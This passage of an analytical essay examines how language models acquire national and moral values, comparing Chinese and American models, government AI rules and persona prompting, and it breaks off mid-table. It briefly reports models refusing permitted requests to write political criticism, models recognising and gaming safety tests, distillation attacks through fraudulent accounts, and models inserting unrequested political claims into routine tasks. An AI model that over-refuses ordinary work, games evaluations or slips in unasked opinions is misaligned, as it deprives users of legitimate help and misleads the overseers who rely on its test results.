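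An observer can sometimes learn an agent's goals by looking inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as proof that he holds them. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether she was calculating the odds or studying Bob, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean.

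The nearest equivalent for a state would be a transcript of its security council. The transcript would be better evidence of the state's values than speeches, but officials also posture in private meetings, and someone would still have to translate what they say.

A large language model does not normally carry out any of these calculations. It learns from text by people who have already separated values from other explanations for behavior. A journalist who writes that Tehran "backed down" has attributed the decision to fear, and a model trained on enough such articles will learn that assumption along with the event.

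### Two designers and a spared city

After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, American leaders remarked that each side tended to read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint, according to Abbe. Restraint is hard to interpret because many motives can produce it.

Take an invented state that could destroy an enemy city during a war and does not. It may hold that civilians are immune from attack, or it may only fear escalation. Suppose that a state which holds civilians immune would show restraint with probability 0.8, and a state which only fears escalation would do so with probability 0.7. Two designers accept these figures. One of them, a trusting man, starts out 70% confident that the state holds civilians immune. The other is suspicious and starts at 20%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,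 their new estimates are

trusting: (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.56 ÷ 0.77 = 73%

suspicious: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.16 ÷ 0.72 = 22%.

The two designers start from the same fact and neither makes an error, but their assistants reach opposite conclusions. The trusting designer's assistant reports that the state will probably spare cities even when it has nothing to fear, so threats against it are unnecessary and might do harm. The suspicious designer's assistant reports that only the threat of retaliation is keeping the city safe.

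More cases of restraint would bring the two designers' estimates together very slowly, because each one multiplies the odds by only 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14. The suspicious designer would need eighteen cases in all to reach 73%, and by then his colleague would be at 96%. The cases would also have to be independent, but decisions by the same leaders in the same war are closer to one observation repeated.

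The designers could tell the two readings apart by looking at a case in which the state has no reason to fear escalation, because the enemy cannot retaliate or because nobody would find out who had struck. Suppose the probability of restraint in such a case is 0.8 if the state holds civilians immune, but only 0.1 if it merely fears escalation. If the state spares the city again, the trusting designer's probability that it holds civilians immune rises from 73% to 96%, and the suspicious designer's rises from 22% to 70%. If it strikes, their probabilities fall to 37% and 6%. Either way, they agree on which reading is more likely. It would also help to know whether the state punishes its own officers for killing civilians when no foreigner is watching.

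The figure of 0.1 is an assumption about how the state reasons. A nervous government might doubt its own secrecy and hold back anyway. If the right figure is 0.6, a second act of restraint raises the suspicious designer's estimate only from 22% to 28%. The designers would then be arguing about the state's caution, which they can't observe any more directly than its values.

Real cases, such as the Iran–Iraq war, are untidy. To the extent that Iran had no chemical weapons, its refusal to use them is no evidence of its values, because a state without gas will refrain from using it whatever it values. Iran also fired missiles at Baghdad after Iraq had attacked Iranian cities. That fits neither designer's reading very well and suggests a third, in which attacking civilians is forbidden until the enemy does it. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a reading that nobody included, so a specialist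 or an Iranian would probably contribute more by naming the missing reading than by adjusting the probabilities of the other two.

### Can an outsider get it right?

The best argument that outsiders cannot infer another people's values, even in principle, combines Quine's work with Armstrong and Mindermann's. Inferring values from conduct requires assumptions that the conduct itself can't provide. An outsider takes these assumptions from her own society, and if she tries to check them, she gets only more words and actions, which she has to interpret using the same assumptions. Like the handicappers, she could grow steadily more confident over a lifetime of studying Iran without becoming more accurate.

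But the same argument applies to people who share a country or even a home. A shopkeeper in Tehran can't observe the values of the men who run Iran, and a wife can't observe her husband's. Both rely on assumptions that no evidence requires them to make. If this is enough to make understanding impossible, then nobody understands anybody, and Iranians are no better placed than Americans to describe Iran. The insider's advantage is that he acquired his assumptions in much the same way as the people he is interpreting, so they are more likely to be correct. This advantage is a matter of degree and varies with the subject. A retired American general, for example, might have more in common with a commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on when to risk an army than a literature student in Tehran does.

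Davidson gives the best argument that outsiders are at a disadvantage but not shut out. He points out that people who say another way of thinking can't be understood usually go on to explain it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for instance, held that the metaphysics of the Hopi language could not be calibrated with that of English, yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences said. In the same way, anyone who can list what Americans fail to grasp about *qeirat* has begun to teach it to them. People who grow up with two cultures are further evidence that someone can move from one set of assumptions to another. In experiments that Abbe describes, bicultural Asian Americans explained behaviour in a more East Asian or a more American way depending on which country's symbols they had just seen.

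The case for a handicap seems much stronger. The handicap is still serious, because outsiders can't feel it. The analysts who dismissed the South African test site thought they were applying common sense and weren't aware of making an assumption about South Africa. Abbe thinks it necessary to imagine the other side's perspective, but she also wants practitioners to seek out information that tests what they imagine, because they can get it wrong. A design team can follow this advice only if it knows what to ask about, so it has to write down its normative assumptions, including figures like the 0.1 for a state that merely fears escalation. Iranians can then dispute assumptions that would otherwise remain an American engineer's unstated sense of what any reasonable government would want.

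## The values language models hold before anyone gives them a nationality

A language model has its own values before any American engineer adds hers. Suppose an officer asks a model to play an adviser in Tehran and describes the man's views on blockades. Her description will leave out his views on mercy, obedience and many other subjects. The model will fill most of those gaps with its default values, so the officer needs to know what they are. She might also wonder whether a Chinese model's defaults would be better suited to playing China.

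### How the values get in

A model picks up the values of the people who wrote its training text, roughly in proportion to how much they wrote and how much of it the developers kept. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports that English makes up 46% of the documents in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, and Chinese makes up less than 6%.

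Developers then teach the model which answers people prefer. They usually start by training it on examples of good answers. Raters next compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The scoring formula assumes that raters usually choose the answer they value more, with some random error, which is the same assumption inverse reinforcement learning makes about a state. The scores therefore also reflect the raters' habits and mistakes. In 2022 OpenAI surveyed 19 of the raters for one of its early assistants, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. But the raters were following OpenAI's instructions, so the company's idea of a good answer probably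 mattered more than their nationality.

Some companies write their rules down and train the model to follow them. Anthropic, an American company, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for the 2023 version of its Claude models' "constitution", and it also chose the few principles in it about considering non-Western perspectives.

A model can also get its values from another model. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than starting from nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted Claude's abilities, but they may have copied its values too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud,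 Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too, but only if both had started from the same base model. Chinese companies mostly build their own base models, so their models would have to pick up American values from what the copied answers openly express.

No state controls everything that shapes a language model's values. China comes closest, because it censors much of what people write in Chinese and decides which chatbots companies may offer the public. But it can't rewrite the English-language web, and it didn't choose the values in any answers its companies copied from American models. The US government has less control over the text and the raters, and it influences models mainly as a customer.

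### Ten Chinese models and ten American ones

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share the values of people in the country that produced them. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 and the World Values Survey's 19 questions about which acts are justifiable.

Each model answered in English and in Chinese under three instructions. One identified it as Chinese, one identified it as American, and one did not mention nationality. Because a model's answers vary by chance, the researchers ran every combination 20 times and averaged the results. They compared these averages with the answers of individual people. The moral foundations data came from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents, and the World Values Survey data came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

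Raw ratings would have been misleading, because some people give high ratings to everything. The researchers therefore standardised each set of answers by subtracting the respondent's own average and dividing by the spread. They treated the result as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question, and measured the angle between a model's arrow and a person's. The cosine of that angle is

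similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are their standardised answers to question i. It is 1 if the two sets of answers follow exactly the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Take some invented ratings, where 10 means always justifiable.

| Act | Model | American | Chinese respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Homosexuality | 9 | 7 | 2 |
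| Beating one's children | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Taking a bribe | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The model and the American both average 5, and the Chinese respondent averages 3. Subtracting the averages gives (2, 4, −4, −2) for the model, (3, 2, −3, −2) for the American and (1, −1, 2, −2) for the Chinese respondent. Dividing by the spread would not change the angles, so the similarities are

model and American: 30 ÷ √(40 × 26) = 0.93

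model and Chinese respondent: −6 ÷ √(40 × 10) = −0.30.

The Chinese respondent is stricter overall, but this does not affect the result because the measure reflects only priorities. Leaving out strictness matters for anyone interested in war, because a person who thinks bombing a city is never justified could get the same score as one who merely thinks it worse than most things.

All the models were closer to the Americans. On the World Values Survey, the average difference was about 0.30. It varied by 0.03, a tenth of that average, with the models' country of origin (about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American models). On the moral foundations, the difference was about 0.175, and the researchers found no evidence that country of origin affected it.

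Asking a model questions in Chinese, or telling it that it was Chinese, helped only slightly. On the World Values Survey, a model's similarity to a respondent was 0.042 higher when the questionnaire was in the respondent's language, and 0.038 higher when the persona had the respondent's nationality. However, a one-line persona is about the weakest method available to designers.

The lean came from a few topics. On the moral foundations, American respondents and the models rated statements about care, such as compassion for people who suffer, above all others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Leaving out the six care statements reduced the difference by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the questions that mattered most concerned homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese respondents found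 the first two less justifiable than Americans did, and the last two more justifiable. No single question accounted for more than about a tenth of the difference. Oddly, Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes. They suspect English text, distillation and the standard practice of training models to be harmless, which is close to training them to score highly on care. If harmlessness training does raise the importance of care, that matters for an Ethical Assistant, because a simulated Chinese or Iranian general may give casualties more weight than the real one would.

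The study has several weaknesses. Five of the 20 models refused some World Values Survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. None of the 19 questions is about war between states. The average Chinese answers are also an imprecise target, because on the moral foundations they were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, although every model leaned toward the Americans much more strongly. An earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues, with only two models from each country, found that the Chinese ones expressed more collectivist values.

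The models are also old. The newest are from mid-2025, a few are from 2023, and the companies have since released several generations. The lean may have shrunk if Chinese companies now depend less on English text and the outputs of American models, but distillation on the scale that Anthropic alleges would tend to preserve it.

### Where the maker matters

Models differ much more by country of origin when researchers ask about governments and leaders. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) worried that direct questions produce unnatural answers, so they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. They then showed each description to the model that had written it, in a new conversation, and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person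 on a five-step scale.

Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models working in Chinese described Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders more favourably than American models working in English did. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. This comparison changes both the language and the maker, but each also made a difference by itself. Every model graded its own descriptions, so some of the difference could come from the grading.

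Models from the same country also differed. Google's model favoured people associated with equality and the environment, while the model from xAI, Elon Musk's company, favoured people associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's was more supportive of Chinese policies and Alibaba's was more international, perhaps because Alibaba wants customers abroad.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports a test of current models by Vals AI, a model evaluation company. The company asked the models hundreds of open questions about China and scored each answer from −1 to +1 for how far it leaned towards official Chinese positions. The Chinese models varied more than their reputation suggests. GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. DeepSeek's latest model often refuses political questions, but other recent Chinese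 models rarely do, and answers that lean pro-China usually endorse the official position. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it flatters the government "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", so the scale itself reflects a national viewpoint.

Chang and colleagues asked DeepSeek and three Western models to rate six leaders in March 2025. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the Western models did, especially in simplified Chinese. But it rated Emmanuel Macron higher still and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among places, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. The Western models' ratings showed little bias toward their makers' countries or opinions. The French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did, and Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy highly while Elon Musk, whose company built Grok, was criticising him.

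In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested whether models would write criticism on request. Its researchers, working in English from Australia, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people can criticise the government freely, such as Britain and Chile, and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as China and Thailand.

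The maker's nationality explains little of this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of the requests about restrictive countries. DeepSeek's two models refused 30% and 35%, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Foreign laws can't be the whole explanation either, because Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but 7.5% of those about other free societies. It may have learned from its training text that Taiwan is a sensitive subject.

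### The language of the question

Most of the models that Vals AI tested, both American and Chinese, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Traditional characters, which people use mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong, seemed to make the answers slightly less favourable than the mainland's simplified characters did.

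The commentator Mendès France (2026) gives a more extreme example in *Europe, we have a problem*. He asked Mistral Medium, a French model, about the camps in Xinjiang. The model denied the camps' existence 69 times out of 70 in Chinese, and never in French or English.

Chinese training text, much of it official, probably explains part of this. The model may also treat the language as a clue about who is asking. To test this, Vals AI told models they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States.

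A model's "default values" are hard to define, because asking a question in Chinese already suggests whose view to take. A navy that tested a model only in English would learn only its English defaults. If the model then read intercepted Chinese documents and reasoned about them in Chinese, its judgments might shift even though no one had changed a setting.

### Private morality and state politics

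The evidence for American values in Chinese models doesn't really conflict with the evidence that the maker matters, because Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, while most of the political tests compare models with each other. A Chinese model can resemble Americans more than Chinese people and still praise Xi more than an American model does. Similarly, DeepSeek rated Xi higher than Western models did but lower than it rated Macron.

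Views on different topics may also enter a model at different stages. Views on divorce or on hitting children probably come from general text, example answers and harmlessness training, which companies everywhere do in similar ways. Views on Xi or Taiwan come from a narrower body of writing that the Chinese state heavily influences, and Chinese companies have legal reasons to correct any remaining views the state objects to.

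Chang and colleagues similarly separate bias that comes from data from bias that comes from guardrails, the restrictions that developers add afterwards. They read DeepSeek's reasoning before it rated Xi. The reasoning described the subject as "highly sensitive" and mentioned avoiding comment on domestic policies, and the answer declared resolute support for his leadership. Ordinary web text would be unlikely to produce that combination. But the same model rated Xi poorly on human rights, which looks like the uncorrected influence of Western news reports.

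Mistral's model does not fit a neat division into stages. Its denials in Chinese concern politics, but the company has no obvious reason to protect Beijing, so they probably come from training text or copied answers. The experiment with scripted Chinese news articles also showed that text alone can change a model's political answers. So both kinds of values probably enter with the text, and guardrails then change mainly the political ones.

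In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed Llama and Qwen models through the later stages of training. They found that the example answers the models were trained on largely fixed their positions on contested topics, and that later training on preferences rarely changed those positions. If this holds for other models, the people who write the example answers influence a model's positions more than the raters do, and a company that distils those examples from an American model imports that model's positions at the most influential point. A fuller test would ask the same Chinese model both the divorce and the Taiwan questions after every stage.

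### What governments require

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "core socialist values". The official list has twelve values, including patriotism and harmony but also democracy, freedom and equality. The rules forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image.

A technical standard turns this into tests. Developers must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that their model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The permitted ones cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't comply by having its model refuse every question about China. This fits Vals AI's finding that most recent Chinese models endorse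 official positions more often than they refuse to answer. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to a model that someone abroad downloads and runs, which may be why GLM could answer so freely.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for open models "founded on American values", but an executive order from the same month requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. A model that plays an Iranian official on request would therefore comply. An Ethical Assistant that scored every plan on how well it fit the principle of government by consent might also comply, if its values were open to inspection. However, the order provides no test for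 distinguishing an American value from an ideological judgment. It also lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, which would probably include the navy's.

Iran's requirements are much vaguer. In 2024 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets cultural policy, approved a national AI document under which the technology is expected to conform to Islamic and Iranian values. It contains nothing like China's question banks. Iranian developers have tended to build on foreign models. PersianMind, which researchers at the University of Tehran released in 2024, is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on Persian text, and the Iranian company Part built its Dorna model on Llama 3. Any moral assumptions in Llama that the Persian training didn't change are presumably still in these models.

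### Whether a state can encode its own values

China's government has more power over its AI companies than almost any other government does, and it has a clear official list of values. But the ten Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested disagreed with the Chinese public about sex, punishment and care. The state probably never tried to encode its values on those subjects, though it may have tried and failed. Its tests mainly cover what might embarrass or endanger the government, and a model can pass them while approving of divorce as strongly as a typical Californian does.

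If Beijing did want a model with Chinese private morality, it would have to be more specific than the twelve core values. "Harmony" and "friendship" don't determine how a model should rate divorce on a scale from 1 to 10, and an American company could adopt most of the twelve without retraining its models. Officials would also have to decide whether to encode what the public believes or what they want it to believe. Robinson's strategists, who disagreed about what America stands for, would face the same choice.

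The United States has the opposite difficulty. American companies' models resemble Americans fairly well, or at least more than they resemble Chinese people, but no American institution decided that they should. The models also differ from one another, as Google's and xAI's do. If a navy officer bought one as the source of "American values", she would get one company's version, which the company could change in the next release.

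Using a Chinese model is also a poor way to represent Chinese values. When prompted in Chinese, it may state the official line on Taiwan accurately, which helps predict what a spokesman will say. Evidence from Haslett and colleagues suggests it would be worse at predicting what a fisherman's family in Hainan would find shameful. To predict that, a planner would have to change the model's defaults, whichever country it came from.

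### What a questionnaire can't show about conduct

Even people's answers to questionnaires can fail to predict how they act. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he wrote afterwards to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not.

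A language model's answers can change with the format of the question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models answered a political questionnaire differently when the researchers reworded the instructions or stopped forcing a choice between the options. Vals AI also got different results, sometimes substantially so, when it required a yes or no. Haslett and colleagues told the models to respond only with a number, so their results describe models under a restriction that few real users impose. Averaging over 20 runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct for the format.

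A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Vals AI found that models reasoned much more often about what response the tester expected when they were forced to answer yes or no. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing safety tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models do. Values questionnaires must be among the easiest tests to recognise, since their questions appear throughout the training text. The resulting answers could look like preference falsification, even though fear did not cause them.

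The Oversight Board's results show how much a model's actions can differ from its stated opinions. Whenever Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave a clear answer on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive country, it answered no, and it nearly always cited human rights. Yet when the researchers asked it for a flyer criticising Xi, it refused all five times. Labelling the model a critic of the Chinese government or a collaborator would therefore not predict very well how it handles the next task. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), by Shen, Clark and Mitra, reports the same kind of mismatch more generally, between the values that models professed and the actions they chose.

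An Ethical Assistant would mostly read documents, run searches and draft plans, as software agents do, and would rarely answer questionnaires. When Vals AI ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, the models' pro-China lean typically decreased. But in some routine tasks, several models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China. Nobody had asked for an opinion on Taiwan, and an officer checking a finished briefing might not notice that it contained one.

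## Giving a model another nation's values by prompt, training or explicit weights

A designer who wants a language model to reason from Iranian or Chinese values instead of its defaults can give those values numerical weights, tell the model in a prompt whose role to play, or train it further. Each method requires a series of small decisions, most of which look technical. An Iranian would probably dispute several of these decisions but would rarely see them.

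### Values as numbers

The designer starts with a list of values, and the list already affects the result. If she enters "honour", "dignity" and "independence" as separate items, something that Iranians may feel as one concern counts three times against "civilian welfare". She then gives each value a weight, scores how well each option serves each value, and adds up the products:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

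where xᵢ is the option's score on value i, wᵢ is the weight of that value, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the Iranian government has to decide whether to accept food shipments on condition that the US Navy inspects them. The designer's invented scores run from 0 to 10.

| Value | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian welfare | 8 | 2 |
| National independence | 3 | 9 |

If welfare has a weight of 0.52 and independence 0.48, the totals are

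accept: 0.52 × 8 + 0.48 × 3 = 5.60

refuse: 0.52 × 2 + 0.48 × 9 = 5.36,

and the simulated Iranian adviser recommends accepting. If the two weights change places, the totals are 5.40 and 5.64, and he recommends refusing.

The designer is unlikely to know the weights that precisely. Suppose she takes them from a survey of 1,499 Iranians, the size of the World Values Survey's sample, in which half put welfare first. The sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the survey is consistent with both sets of weights and both recommendations. She is also guessing when she uses the share of people who put welfare first as the weight on welfare. A weight describes how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and few surveys measure that.

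The designer can have a language model supply the weights. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, defined ten cultural variables, such as religiosity and national pride, with 32 possible settings between them. A model rated each setting from one to five on each of the six moral foundations, and a team of anthropologists checked the resulting table of 192 numbers. The researchers also had a model invent a person for each of the 93,312 possible combinations of settings. Although every combination appeared exactly once, the model placed most of these people in North America and Europe, and more in the United States than in any other country. Weights supplied by a model may therefore reflect that model's defaults.

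Explicit numbers are still easier to correct than anything inside a language model. An Iranian critic could read the table, object that 3 is far too high a score for letting an enemy decide who eats, and see how a lower score changed the advice.

### Telling the model whom to play

A persona prompt can be a single sentence. One common wording, given as an example in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, casts the model as "an average human being born in China and living in China". The word "average" is itself a choice to represent the middle of a population. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) use similar wording in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* but say they don't believe such an average human being exists.

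Yan Tao and colleagues tested national prompts in a widely cited 2024 study in PNAS Nexus, which Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) describe in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. Tao's team placed five GPT models on the World Values Survey's cultural map. When the prompt named no nationality, all five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the later models closer to its people's values for 71–81% of countries, but the models still leaned Western. Haslett and colleagues found that a one-line persona had only a slight effect on Chinese and American models.

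An Ethical Assistant would usually need to answer as an official, not an average citizen, so the designer has to name a job as well as a country. Eren and colleagues gave five open models 234 occupations and no nationality. The answers stayed mostly in the Western-leaning part of the cultural map. Answers for intelligence analysts and auditors moved towards the secular side. Those for religious occupations moved towards the traditional side but were still closest to the English-speaking group of countries. If a prompt asks for "a senior cleric in Qom", "cleric" may pull the answer towards an English-speaking church while "Qom" pulls it towards Iran.

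The language and layout of the prompt also affect a model's moral judgments. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's judgments varied with the language of the question, but not in ways that matched real moral differences between countries. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral answers. A designer might therefore change the answers unintentionally by choosing one set of labels over the other.

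### The right average and the wrong people

Researchers check whether a prompt worked by comparing the model's answers with survey answers, but comparing averages is a poor test. Suppose half of a country's people rate the importance of God in their lives as 1 and the other half rate it as 10. The average is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half would match that average, even though nobody in the country gave either answer. A strategist who relied on it would expect a mild reaction to the bombing of a shrine, when half the population would be outraged.

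Researchers therefore compare whole distributions, usually with the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It treats the model's answers as piles of earth along the scale and measures the least work that would reshape them into the human piles. On a ten-point scale,

W = (|F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|) ÷ 9,

where F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for the model. Since 9 steps is the longest possible move, W runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for opposite extremes.

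In the divided country, F(k) is 0.5 at every point from 1 to 9. For the model, G(k) is 0 up to 4, 0.5 at 5, and 1 from 6 onwards. The differences add up to 4, so W is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44, which shows an error that the average did not. But a model that always answered 1 would score slightly worse, at 0.50, even though it would match half the population and the first model matches nobody. A designer should therefore look at the distributions themselves as well as the distance.

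Czolgowski and Iyasele found a model that behaved much like the one in the example. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% gave God a 10. When the Polish model Bielik played such a man, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, at a distance of 0.365. Google's Gemma 3 answered 7 for almost everyone, which was close to the Slovak and American averages of 6.4 and 6.7, so a test that compared only averages would have made the model look quite accurate for both countries.

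### Playing an Egyptian or predicting one

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt mentions a country. The study put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The questions covered 13 language-country pairs, which did not include Iran: Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco; English for Britain, Kenya and the United States; Spanish for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico; French for Canada; Hindi for India; Russian for Russia; and Chinese for China.

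Each question came with one of four prompts. One used the local language without naming a country. Another said the user was from a particular country, a third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and the last asked how someone from there would answer.

The researchers first measured the distance between the survey answers and the model's answer in English with no country named. They then measured the distance again for each prompt. The difference is their measure of success:

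alignment = distance before − distance after.

A positive number means the prompt brought the model's answers closer to those of the country's people. For questions whose options have no natural order, they used total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
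| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from …" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from …" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from … would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of naming the country worked about equally well. The improvements were modest. The best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Its answers moved by 0.261 on average to get 0.073 closer, so much of the movement was in the wrong direction or went too far. Gemini's score is also less impressive than it looks, because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions and often refused in Arabic.

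The study's 21,008 responses amount to one for each combination of model, prompt, question and language-country pair. A single answer can't match a divided population, so even a perfect guesser would not have reached a distance of zero. On a question with ordered options, the best guess would be the median answer. The study therefore tests whether a model can find the middle of a country's opinion, but gives little evidence of whether it knows how people there disagree.

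Results differed widely between countries. The figures below are for the prediction prompt, with the three Arabic-speaking countries averaged.

| Country | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

Prompting worked best for Jordan in three of the four models, and it also worked well for China, Kenya and Colombia. The models' defaults were already closer to Canada, so the prompt had less to correct there, and Qwen's corrections made its answers worse overall. Jordan's better result therefore doesn't mean that the models represent Jordanians more accurately than Canadians. The models' answers seem to reflect that Jordan is more religious than the English-speaking world, but not how Canada differs from Britain.

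The gains by subject fit this reading. All four models improved most clearly on religion and science, where GPT-5.4 gained 0.187, and had much more trouble with trust in institutions and with democracy. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' reported trust in institutions and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents report. The survey may explain part of the second error, since list experiments suggest that some Chinese respondents overstate their trust. An adviser on a naval crisis would need to know about trust in the government and the armed forces at least as much as about belief in God.

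Wedgwood and colleagues also tested models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers from its own region. The answers from Jais, the Arabic model, moved slightly further from those of the people it was supposed to describe. These models are much smaller than the commercial ones, so the comparison does not show that local training is useless.

For an Ethical Assistant, the difference between the last two prompts matters more than the scores. A model given "How would an Egyptian answer?" has to represent a view, while one told to "answer as if you are Egyptian" has to speak as though it endorsed that view. Representing the view seems to work better, which suits Robinson's forecasting component, but a model that plays an adviser in Tehran through a long exercise has to speak as though it endorsed the adviser's views. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe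 a similar gap in results from a benchmark by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto. Models could often state what percentage of a group would choose each answer, yet failed to produce those percentages when they answered repeatedly as members of the group. A designer could therefore ask the model for the percentages first, then draw the simulated person's opinions from them at random.

### Fine-tuning on answers and texts

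A designer who fine-tunes a model has to choose what it learns from. Local texts also reflect their writers' purposes, as the scripted Chinese news articles do. The content of the texts may matter more than their language. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which a model that learned Japanese moral norms from English examples outperformed one that learned Western norms from Japanese examples.

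A developer who trains a model on survey answers has to decide how to handle disagreement among the respondents. If 40% of a group answer 10 and 35% answer 1, the developer can include both answers in proportion or train only on the most common one. The second option leaves out everyone who answered differently.

Czolgowski and Iyasele trained models on the most common answer. They divided survey respondents from the United States, China and Slovakia into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. Three small open models then answered the question about God 100 times as a member of each group. None did best on the country closest to its origin. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did worst on Chinese respondents, at a distance of 0.436, because it answered 7 or 8 when 52% of them had answered 1.

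The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five groups each had described worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Bielik's training took less than 14 minutes and used 1,180 examples, all from questions unrelated to religion. The researchers kept the question about God for the test.

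| Groups tested | Change in distance for Bielik | Change in distance for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
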